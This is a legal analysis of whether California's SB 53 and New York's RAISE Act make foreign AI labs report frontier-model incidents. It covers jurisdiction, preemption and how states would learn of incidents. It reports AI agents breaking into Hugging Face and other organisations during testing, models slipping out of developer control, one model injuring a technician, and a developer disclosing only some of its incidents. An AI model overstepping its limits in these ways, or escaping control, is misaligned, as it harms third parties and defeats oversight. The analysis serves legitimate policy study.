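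DeepSeek also appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a summary prepared for the Assembly's floor vote. It quotes a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the bill would miss small developers of powerful models, giving DeepSeek as an example. They objected to the size thresholds, not to the difficulty of reaching a Chinese company. Their choice of example suggests they did not think foreign labs were exempt.

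The floor summary also estimates that the state's Department of Justice might need at least a few hundred thousand dollars if it hired staff to bring cases. That would pay for only a few lawyers, who would struggle to pursue companies overseas. But the estimate is weak evidence of the law's intended reach, because it is a minimum and nobody knew how many cases there would be.

In his signing statement, quoted by Baker Botts, Governor Newsom described an opportunity to provide "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". This slightly favours the narrow reading, since a blueprint is for other governments to copy, but his hopes for the law's influence don't show what its reporting section covers.

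Cal OES invites frontier developers and members of the public to file SB 53 reports confidentially through its web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The page doesn't limit reports by where the incident happened or where the developer is based, so a foreign lab that is unsure whether it must report can still do so. But the page is not a legal interpretation, and the office's limited power to make regulations doesn't extend to defining the law's territorial reach.

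### The model held back

California and New York differ most in a case like this. Suppose a Seoul lab sells a chatbot in both states and loses control of an unreleased successor, which injures a technician in Busan. New York's clause exempts the lab from reporting the incident, but on the broad reading of SB 53, the lab must report it to California within 15 days.

The text favours California here. The reporting duty falls on the developer and covers all of its frontier models. The law plainly applies to unreleased models when the developer is Californian, because large developers must send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using their models internally. According to the September analysis, this matters because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment". Nothing in the text gives a Korean company in the same market a lighter duty. If that company were exempt, a San Francisco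 lab would have to report an accident with an unreleased model while its competitor from Seoul could keep quiet about an identical one.

The lab's best reply comes from *Sullivan*, where California's unfair competition law didn't cover Oracle's conduct in other states even though Oracle had its headquarters in California. Selling a chatbot in California is a weaker connection than being based there, so it shouldn't bring everything the Seoul lab does in Busan under SB 53. The chatbot's customers have never used the successor, and they may never be able to.

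That reply is strong if the relevant conduct is the accident, but much weaker if it is the failure to report, because the lab has chosen to do business in a state that requires developers to send it reports. California also has a practical reason to want this report, because the lab could start selling the successor there a month later, and Cal OES would know nothing about the accident unless the lab had reported it.

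SB 53 is better read as requiring the lab to report, though the question is close and a court could reasonably decide otherwise. The statute places the duty on the developer, so a court that wanted some connection with California would most naturally look to the developer's business there.

A cautious lab would probably file, since a report needs only four items and the state keeps it confidential. But California may pass reports to the federal government, and a Chinese company might worry about that more than about a fine of up to $1 million. If such a company did not file, its lawyers could defend the decision with a plausible argument based on Anderson's case and *Sullivan*.

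### The other three cases

| Test case | Broad reading | Narrow reading | More likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model on sale | Must report | Must report if sales in California are enough, but not if the incident must happen there | Must report |
| The model held back | Must report | Needn't report | Probably must report |
| The free download | Must report | Depends on whether availability in California is enough | Uncertain, but somewhat more likely that it must report |
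| The model kept at home | Must report | Needn't report | Probably needn't report |

California has the strongest case for requiring a report when the incident involves a model sold in the state. The developer does business in California, and Californians use the same model. If a thief steals a chatbot's weights and uses them to hurt someone in Seoul, Californians have an obvious interest in knowing what the stolen model can do. Only the strictest narrow reading of SB 53 would excuse the lab from reporting, and that reading would also exempt many accidents involving San Francisco companies.

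With the free download, the model is in California but the developer has no office, customers or contracts there, so a test based on the developer's business would favour the developer. The state could answer that SB 53 regulates releasing a model to everyone, including Californians, since a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model. That argument is reasonable, but a worldwide release isn't aimed at California in particular, and the presumption gives a court some reason to hesitate.

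Read literally, the law requires a report even from a foreign lab that keeps its model in its home country and does no business in California. The presumption against extraterritoriality is strongest in this case, because the lab's only link to California is the duty to report there. If that link were enough, the presumption would have almost no effect on reporting laws. A court would probably conclude that legislators didn't mean to impose the duty on a company with no other connection to the state.

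As under New York's law, that could change if thieves ran a stolen copy of the model in San Jose and used it to injure someone in Oakland. The lab could then have to report even under a narrow reading of SB 53, although a California court might still have no power over a company that had never done business in the state.

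## Constitutional limits on reaching a foreign developer

Even if a state statute requires a foreign lab to report an accident, the state may be unable to enforce it, because the US Constitution limits what a state can do to companies outside its borders. A court would normally decide first whether it has jurisdiction over the lab. If it does, it would then consider whether the state's rule interferes with commerce or foreign policy, or conflicts with federal law.

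### Personal jurisdiction

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so it can hardly dispute a San Francisco court's jurisdiction over it. A lab in Seoul could, and if it succeeded, the court would dismiss the case without considering whether the lab had hidden anything.

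The lab would base its objection on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which prevents a state's courts from judging an outsider with too little connection to the state. A court with "general" jurisdiction over a company can hear any claim against it, wherever the events happened. A state's courts have this jurisdiction only if the company is "essentially at home" in the state, which normally means it is incorporated or has its headquarters there.

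In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), Argentine residents sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the military dictatorship kidnap, torture and kill workers. California accounted for 2.4% of Daimler's worldwide sales, but the US Supreme Court held that this didn't make the company at home there. A foreign lab with many Californian customers is in much the same position, so general jurisdiction won't help the state in any of the four test cases.

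Companies can also consent to jurisdiction. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania treat a railway's registration to do business there as consent to be sued on any claim. New York's Court of Appeals held in *Aybar v. Aybar* (2021) that registering in New York is not such consent. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT that names contacts for official inquiries, but the statement isn't required to include consent to be sued.

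The states would therefore need "specific" jurisdiction. This requires that the company deliberately acted in the state ("purposeful availment"), for instance by selling its products there, and that the claim "arise out of or relate to" those activities. It must also be reasonable for the court to hear the case.

Two Supreme Court decisions show how close the connection must be. *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) concerned accidents in Montana and Minnesota involving cars that Ford had originally sold in other states. Ford argued that its business there hadn't caused the accidents. The Court allowed the cases to continue because Ford had advertised, sold and serviced the same models in Montana and Minnesota, and the victims lived and were injured there.

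In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), hundreds of patients from other states sued Bristol-Myers Squibb in California over its blood thinner Plavix. The company sold a lot of Plavix in California, but these patients hadn't bought it, taken it or suffered harm there. The Supreme Court held that California courts couldn't hear their claims.

California has a good case for jurisdiction over a lab that sells the model involved in an incident to Californians. Suppose a Seoul lab has thousands of paying users in Los Angeles. Thieves copy its chatbot and use it to injure someone in Busan, and the lab never reports the incident. The victim probably couldn't sue the lab in California, for the same reason that the out-of-state patients couldn't sue Bristol-Myers Squibb there. But the state's claim would be that the lab failed to report an incident involving a product Californians use.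 That claim relates much more closely to the lab's sales in California than the victim's does.

Jurisdiction is harder to justify when the model that failed is a successor the lab has held back, because Californians have never used it. In *Ford*, the Court relied on Ford's having sold the same vehicle models in the state, and expressly did not decide what would happen if Ford had marketed them only elsewhere. California could argue that the lab profits from a market whose rules require developers to report, and that an accident with one model is evidence of how carefully the lab handles the others. The lab would answer that selling one product doesn't expose a company to claims about all of its products.

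The lab has the better argument if the two models have little in common except their developer. SB 53 could then require a report that no California court had the power to order. California would have a stronger case if the lab had trained the successor on conversations with Californian users, or had used the successor to train the chatbot on sale in California.

Legislators could also strengthen the connection by allowing developers to sell a model in the state only if they report incidents involving all their frontier models. A lab that hid an incident would then break a condition of its California sales, so it could hardly argue that the state's claim was unrelated to those sales.

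With the free download, the main difficulty is purposeful availment. *Briskin v. Shopify*, a 2025 decision by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, helps the state somewhat. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, bought sportswear on his phone from a website that used the Canadian company Shopify to process payments. He alleged that Shopify had installed tracking software on the phone and collected his data, knowing that he was in California. The court held that he could sue in California even though Shopify treated customers everywhere alike.

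After *Briskin*, a foreign lab that runs a chatbot for users in California can't escape jurisdiction merely because it offers the same service worldwide. But a lab that posts its weights online may not know who downloads them, has no continuing contact with those users' computers, and earns nothing from the downloads. A court would probably find that it lacked jurisdiction over the lab unless the lab had done something else in California, such as selling technical support. *Briskin* is also only persuasive authority in California's own courts, where the attorney general would probably bring the case.

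New York's courts need authority from a state statute as well as the Constitution. The statute, section 302 of the Civil Practice Law and Rules, covers claims arising from business that a company transacts in New York, among other things. Releasing model weights for free fits that description poorly. A lab that distributed its weights through Hugging Face, which is headquartered in New York, would have at least one connection with the state, but a free account is a weak basis for suing the lab there.

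Neither state's courts would have jurisdiction over a foreign lab that kept its model in its own country, even if thieves ran a stolen copy in San Jose or Queens. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that jurisdiction must depend on connections that the defendant itself created with the state, so the thieves' decision to run the copy there wouldn't count. The RAISE Act could therefore require the lab to report the stolen copy in Queens, but New York's courts would have no power to punish it for failing to do so.

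Even if a lab has dealings with the state, the court must consider whether hearing the case would be reasonable. In *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), a Taiwanese company wanted a Japanese valve maker to share the cost of settling a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident in California. The Supreme Court ruled that California courts could not hear the claim, citing the burden on the Japanese company of defending itself there and the state's slight interest in a dispute between two foreign firms. California would have a much stronger interest in a missing incident report, because the report was due to its own officials.

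Due process also limits which state's law a court may apply. *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985) requires a significant connection between the state and the claim. Selling the affected model in California is probably enough. If the lab does no business in the state and has kept the model in its home country, California probably couldn't impose the reporting duty even if the lab agreed to appear in court.

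### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden commerce excessively, even when Congress hasn't passed a law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act discriminates, because a lab in San Francisco must report at least as much as one in Seoul. The Seoul lab would have to argue that the state was regulating commerce beyond its borders, or that the law's burden on commerce clearly outweighed its local benefits.

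*Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989) used to be a strong precedent for the argument that a state cannot regulate commerce beyond its borders. Connecticut had required brewers to promise that their prices in the state were no higher than in neighbouring states, which in practice restricted what they could charge in those states. The Supreme Court struck the law down, writing that a state may not regulate commerce "wholly outside of the State's borders", even if that commerce has effects inside the state.

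Pork producers relied on *Healy* when they challenged a California law against selling meat from pigs kept in very small pens. California imports almost all of its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The producers lost in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that affect business elsewhere, and the majority read *Healy* as a case about price controls that favoured local interests.

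But *Ross* left limits on a state's reach. The majority distinguished California's pork law from a law that directly regulates out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. SB 53 would come close to the second kind of law if a court applied it to a lab that did no business in California and kept its model in its home country.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015) could also help foreign labs. California required sellers of fine art to pay the artist 5% of the price if the sale took place or the seller lived in California. The court struck down the rule for sales outside California, even by California residents. Sellers who couldn't find the artist had to send the money to a California state agency, but the court focused on where the sale took place, not where the payment was due. A lab that had held back a model could argue that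 where the accident happened matters more than where the report must be sent.

California could reply that *Sam Francis* came before *Ross*, and that a royalty changes the terms of a sale while a report doesn't change the lab's business. The state has the better argument if the lab sells the affected model in California. Its argument is less certain for a model the lab has held back, because even the seller's living in California wasn't enough of a connection in *Sam Francis*.

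Opponents of state AI laws argue that regulating frontier models differs from regulating pork. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told a congressional subcommittee that complying with California's pork law didn't change the product itself ("a pig is a pig"), whereas rules about training would produce a different model for everyone (Frazier, 2025, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*). He added that labs can't afford a separate training run for each of the fifty states.

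This is a serious argument against conflicting rules on how to train a model, but it is weaker against a duty to report accidents, which doesn't require the lab to change the model. If California required a lab to remove a capability that Texas required it to keep, one model couldn't satisfy both states. But the lab could send the same description of an accident to all fifty states. Different deadlines and definitions would still mean legal work, but the cost would be small compared with training a frontier model. Frazier himself accepts that states may "specify disclosure obligations in particular contexts".

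A court would weigh the small burden of filing a report against the report's local benefit. That benefit is clearest if the model is sold in the state and less certain if nobody there can use it.

Courts have also become less willing to assume that online companies can't adapt to each state's law. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* points out that a federal court struck down a New York internet law in the 1990s because websites couldn't tell where their users were. Companies can now use geolocation to vary their services by state. The essay concludes that someone challenging a state AI law should have to prove that compliance is infeasible or too costly, not just complain of a "patchwork".

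Geolocation helps New York defend its law more than it helps California, because only New York's statute expressly depends on the model's connection with the state. The essay also describes state AI laws as not purporting to regulate conduct "occurring wholly outside the state", but SB 53 would regulate such conduct if read broadly. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests that New York's territorial clause could help the law survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge.

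### Foreign commerce

States face a stricter test when they burden trade with other countries. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), local governments in California taxed shipping containers that Japanese companies used only for international trade. Japan already taxed the same containers in full. The Supreme Court struck the tax down because it exposed the companies to double taxation and prevented the federal government from "speaking with one voice" on foreign trade.

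A foreign lab could argue that it already reports to its own government, and that the federal government should set a single national policy on AI accidents abroad. The second argument is more serious, particularly if foreign governments object. The first is weaker because two governments can read the same report without depriving the lab of anything, whereas a company that pays the same tax twice has less money.

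*Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994) makes that concern harder for a lab to rely on. California taxed corporations on a share of their multinational group's worldwide income. Barclays, a British bank, complained about the cost of supplying information on its foreign operations, and its home government objected to the system. The Court upheld the tax, noting that California accepted reasonable approximations when exact figures would be too costly, and that Congress had known about the foreign objections but hadn't prohibited the method.

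*Barclays* is probably the best precedent for a state that wants information from a foreign lab doing business there. The bank had to describe its worldwide operations, while an incident report has only four items. But California needed the bank's figures to tax business done in the state, and it has a weaker reason to ask about a model the lab has never offered there.

The Court also held that statements of federal policy without the force of law couldn't invalidate California's tax. A State Department letter objecting to SB 53 might influence a judge, but it wouldn't by itself excuse a lab from reporting.

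### Foreign affairs

Two Supreme Court decisions limit state laws that interfere with foreign policy. *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) concerned an Oregon law that let people in other countries inherit property only if their governments met certain conditions. An East German family lost an inheritance under it. The federal government had said that applying the law in this case wouldn't unduly interfere with its foreign relations, but the Court struck the law down because it led state judges to examine how communist governments treated their citizens.

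*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to incident reporting because it concerned a California law that required companies to provide information about events abroad. Insurers doing business in the state had to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could make claims. The president had meanwhile made agreements with Germany, Austria and France that favoured voluntary settlements through an international commission. The Court struck down the law by five votes to four because it conflicted with that foreign policy.

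Suppose California demands a report from a Chinese lab that sells a frontier model in the state and has lost control of it in Hangzhou. The lab could point out that the United States is negotiating with China on AI, including through a planned channel for incidents. It could argue that a state demand backed by fines would make those talks harder, just as California's earlier demand threatened to undermine the insurance agreements.

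This argument is weaker because a negotiation isn't an agreement. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let a presidential memorandum override state criminal procedure, and described *Garamendi* as involving a narrow set of agreements to settle claims. The Chinese lab would have a much better case if the two governments signed an agreement that labs would report accidents only to federal officials, in confidence. Even then, California could argue that it was protecting residents from a present danger, while the insurance law in *Garamendi* concerned events in Europe more than half a century earlier.

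*Zschernig* fits SB 53 poorly, even though it doesn't require a conflict with federal policy. SB 53 treats Korean, French and Chinese labs alike and doesn't require officials to judge any foreign government. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), the Ninth Circuit applied reasoning similar to *Zschernig*'s to strike down a California law that gave victims of the Armenian Genocide more time to bring insurance claims. That law concerned a particular historical event, and the court found that it expressed a political view on foreign affairs. SB 53 applies generally and takes no position on another country's conduct.

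How officials enforce the law could change that assessment. If the attorney general pursued only Chinese labs, or demanded to know whether China's army had access to their weights, the state would start to look as if it had its own China policy. A court would be more likely to accept the state asking every developer the same question about what caused an accident.

### Federal preemption

Congress can override state law but has not passed a general law on frontier AI. In December 2025 President Trump instead tried to restrain the states through Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband funds. The funding restriction could pressure a state to repeal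 its law, but it doesn't give a foreign lab a defence.

The task force started work on 9 January 2026. Mondaq's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* lists interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal statutes or regulations among the task force's possible grounds for suing. But the task force can't cancel a state law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must first refer the law, the Justice Department must then sue, and a court must grant an injunction. Until then, developers still have to comply.

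The administration's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order appears to have been in Colorado, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that the only state AI law the order named was Colorado's law against discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over that law on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later.

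The Justice Department's argument against Colorado's AI law is based on equal protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026), so a foreign lab could reuse little of it. xAI's own complaint is more relevant. It alleged that Colorado was regulating people and companies outside the state and burdening interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. xAI also argued that the law compelled speech, but a lab in Hangzhou would struggle to make that claim because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

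The Colorado case set no precedent on these questions. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its law in May, before a court had ruled. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A separate xAI lawsuit, against California's law on disclosing training data, had reached the Ninth Circuit by April. It could produce a more useful ruling because that law, like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, requires developers to disclose information.

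In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a state AI law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Even if the commission is right about Colorado, it would have to identify a different conflict to override a duty to report accidents.

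Congress could settle the matter by statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but narrower proposals followed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June. They introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan announced on 19 November that its preemption clause would change.

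| Federal proposal | Which incidents developers would report | Effect on state reporting laws |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, June 2026 | No actual harm needed; deception of the developer left out | Three-year preemption |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | Any theft of weights or loss of control, harm from catastrophic risk, and some deception | No "new substantive obligations" on incident reporting |
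| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Full text not yet released | More protective state laws survive; weaker ones give way |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* is the source for the June draft's definition and notes that the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is wider than California's or New York's because a theft or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Reports would go to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

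The bill's original wording leaves it unclear whether SB 53 would stay in force. A duty that California enacted in 2025 might not count as a "new" obligation, or "new" might mean any obligation beyond the federal ones. According to Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill, wanted a guarantee that state laws would remain in force until their federal replacements were ready.

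Trahan's revision would create a different problem, because a state law can be stronger than the federal one in one respect and weaker in another. New York's 72-hour deadline might be more protective than the federal deadline, while its requirement that a theft cause injury would be less protective. Lawmakers would have to say whether to compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision, and who would decide.

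As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day of its introduction (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Another House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives), would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so supporters would have to reintroduce them in the next one.

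### Whether states should do this

Supporters of a single federal rule argue that AI safety is a national problem. Frazier believes the security risks of frontier models make regulating them an exclusively federal responsibility. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models, arguing that states lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

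The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that most of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Because the estimate covers all state AI laws, it is a poor measure of what a four-item incident report costs.

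OpenAI wants state laws to lead to a federal law that would replace them, an approach its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism". The company praises the laws in California, New York and Illinois as a foundation, but wants Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. Until then, Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, encourages states to pass matching laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). Lehane adds that states shouldn't have to manage significant national security risks.

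OpenAI's June proposal would have required reports of incidents "involving deployed models". If Congress adopted that wording and preempted state law, a foreign lab might not have to tell any American government about an accident with a model it had not released or had kept in its home country. A month after the proposal, an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face breach.

Defenders of state action reply that no federal alternative exists yet. The Harvard Law Review essay describes how states often respond first to a new technology, and Congress later decides whether the country needs uniform rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also treats the states as places to test regulation, noting that moderate bills became law while the most demanding ones failed. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

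Some of them would support a federal law on different terms. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed by then. But he judged it harmful overall as written, because its sweeping preemption of state laws would remove state protections.

The case for federal action is stronger for foreign labs than for American ones. The federal government has intelligence agencies and diplomats, and it can deal with Beijing without raising the problems in *Zschernig* or *Garamendi*. If no single state has jurisdiction over a foreign company, federal courts can also hear some federal claims against it based on its connections with the whole country. A lab with a few customers in each state might therefore have to answer to a federal court, even though it could defeat a suit by California.

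But those advantages would matter only if Congress required foreign labs to report. Current federal arrangements for testing frontier models before release are voluntary, and the five developers that CSIS lists as participants are all American companies or their subsidiaries. If Congress preempted the state laws before creating a duty that clearly covered accidents abroad, a lab in Seoul that now has to report to California could stop doing so.

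## How word of an incident could reach the state directly

If an unreleased model injures a technician at a lab in Seoul, California can act only if someone tells its officials about the accident. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and says that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

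All of those depend on someone outside the company learning of the incident or someone inside it deciding to talk. The outsiders who could notice differ across the four test cases.

| Test case | Who outside the developer might notice an incident |
|---|---|
| The model on sale | Customers, independent researchers, anyone the model harms |
| The model held back | Contractors, testing companies, cloud providers, anyone it harms outside the lab |
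| The free download | Anyone running a copy, perhaps before the developer hears of it |
| The model kept at home | As for the model held back, plus any customers in the home market |

### The developer's reasons to report or stay silent

The developer has the activity logs and the staff who were running the model, but it may still take a long time to understand what happened. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic found its own three intrusions only by searching about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's disclosure. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, described that search to California legislators on 10 August, at a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). A lab that never searched its logs might never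 find such cases, and California's 15-day reporting period would then never start, because it runs from discovery.

Once a lab knows about a reportable incident, filing a report is easy and confidential. In California, hiding the incident could bring a large developer a fine of up to $1 million, though a smaller developer doesn't risk a fine. A large foreign lab might expect to pay far less than the maximum. Suppose it thinks there is a one in ten chance that California will ever find out, and a one in three chance that the state could then win in court and collect. The expected fine is at most about $33,000, which may be less than the lab's lawyers would charge to work out whether the incident qualified.

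Filing also carries risks that are harder to predict. The attorney general may see the report and start asking questions, and a lab in Hangzhou would have to consider how its own government would react to its reporting an accident to an American one. OpenAI's experience gives a foreign lab reasons both to report and to stay quiet. OpenAI publicly admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and less than four months later California sued it. But the complaint also accuses the company of disclosing only some of its incidents, so keeping quiet about the rest didn't protect it.

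A lab is much more likely to report an incident when it expects the news to come out anyway. OpenAI identified its models as the attackers five days after Hugging Face published an account of the break-in. A lab faces no such pressure when a model injures someone inside a closed laboratory and the witnesses all work for the company.

A developer whose incidents are already public may also want its competitors to face the same duty. That could be one reason OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had opposed, a reversal Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

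When a model is free to download, its developer may have no information about an incident to pass on. Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the August hearing that developers can't observe how people use a model once they have downloaded its weights.

### Whether anyone has filed

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She later asked Jonathan Snow of Cal OES whether the portal had received any reports. Snow replied, without saying yes or no, that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold. He had already told the committee that the summer's incidents came to light because the companies disclosed them voluntarily.

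Bauer-Kahan also said it was no secret that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for a reportable incident. If she meant the computing threshold, outside estimates from the time contradict her, since they put a few models above it. She went on to describe loss of control as reportable only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage, but a single injury is enough. She chairs the responsible committee and still misread the definition, so a lab in Seoul with no American lawyers could easily misread it too.

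No public evidence has appeared since August that any developer, Californian or foreign, has filed an incident report under SB 53. That doesn't prove that anyone has broken the law, because the definition of a reportable incident is so narrow that perhaps none has qualified. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests, so a developer could have filed one without the public knowing. Snow said his office had briefed frontier developers on their obligations after the summer's incidents and had scheduled further sessions. He didn't say whether any foreign developer had taken part.

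Cal OES's first annual summary, due on 1 January, should provide the first official figures. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists no summaries filed so far. Johnson (2025), a reporter at the news site CalMatters, points out that the summary won't name the models involved. A total of zero could mean that nothing reportable had happened, that developers had ignored the law, or that they had never looked for incidents.

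### Tips from employees, customers and researchers

Both developers and members of the public can report incidents through the Cal OES portal, and New York's office must offer the same once the RAISE Act takes effect, according to IRMI, which publishes on insurance and risk management. Neither statute limits "a member of the public" to residents of the state or the United States, so an engineer in Busan can report an accident at her own lab.

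Both laws prescribe the same four items for reports from the public as for reports from developers. The engineer could cover all four in one sentence by writing that on 3 March an unreleased model operating the lab's robotics workshop ignored a command to stop and broke a technician's wrist, that this was a loss of control causing bodily injury, and that it happened during internal use. She should also give the names of the lab and the model, the city and any evidence she has. None of these is on the statutory list, but an official could do very little without them.

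An outsider will find it hardest to explain why the incident qualifies. A customer in Osaka whose software agent has caused an injury can describe the injury, but probably doesn't know whether the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and many of the developer's own staff may not know either. The customer can report anyway without risking a penalty under either law for a mistaken tip, since both penalize only large developers.

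Independent researchers can examine a model that is on sale or free to download. If a developer has never offered a model to anyone, it has no customers and these researchers have no access to it, so tips would have to come from employees, contractors or an outside company that had tested it. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but an engineer in Busan, for example, would also have to consider her contract and her own country's secrecy laws.

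Employees sometimes notice risks before an incident happens. *Incident 1604*, an entry on the Hugging Face breach in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn them about security, and that the executives ignored them. Most people would also take such a warning to their own management. An employee in Seoul who got the same response might next try a Korean regulator or newspaper, and may never have heard of Cal OES.

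If she does write to Cal OES, her report may go unread, because both Cal OES and New York's DIGIT may choose whether to review reports from the public. Neither statute sets a deadline for that decision or requires the office to answer her or contact the lab. Her report could also be left out of California's annual summary, which covers only incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed", according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York's summary has the same limit, but DIGIT may add any other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could mention that it had received several tips about labs abroad even if it hadn't investigated them.

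Giving the offices this discretion makes sense because a form that anyone in the world can fill in will attract hoaxes, complaints about rude chatbots and accusations from competitors. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that as California starts to apply the law, it must decide, among other things, how to sort information about incidents. One of those colleagues, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES, so at least one person there has already thought about the problem.

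A sensible rule would have Cal OES read specific tips about unreleased foreign models first. If a San Francisco developer hides an accident, a California court can punish the developer, and former colleagues and local reporters may hear about the accident anyway. If the accident happens in Busan, the engineer's message may be the only one Cal OES gets. She could send it within an hour, but under the present rules Cal OES could leave it unread for a year.

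### Victims who notice first

A company attacked by an AI agent may detect the intrusion before the agent's developer does. Hugging Face, the clearest example, had logs of the intrusion, but only OpenAI had the information linking them to its own test.

Other victims notice nothing. Snow told the hearing that the harm had reached businesses that "had no idea that this was happening". Guru said the three organisations Anthropic's models had entered had names very similar to those of the made-up targets in the test, and that Anthropic notified them after finding the intrusions in its logs. Such a firm has no reason to suspect an AI developer it has never dealt with.

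A victim sees only the resulting intrusion, so even an alert one will struggle to tell which model the attacker used. Thomas McClellan of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, told legislators that it would be very difficult to identify attacks launched through a frontier model. According to Guru, one reason is that attackers break an operation into small steps, give the simpler ones to less capable downloadable models, and return to a frontier model to finish.

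Investigating an incident can also be difficult. According to Gleason, when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on it, safeguards stopped leading closed models from processing the data, so its staff had to use a Chinese open-weight model. A small water utility, without Hugging Face's many AI specialists, would have much less chance of working out what had happened.

Suppose thieves steal a model from the lab in Seoul and use it to shut down computers at a hospital in Fresno. Cal OES could well hear about the attack the same day, because the state's cybersecurity centre is part of the office. But the hospital would describe it as a cyberattack, not an AI incident. Unless the thieves boasted or the lab came forward, officials could know the full damage without learning that a frontier model had been stolen in Korea.

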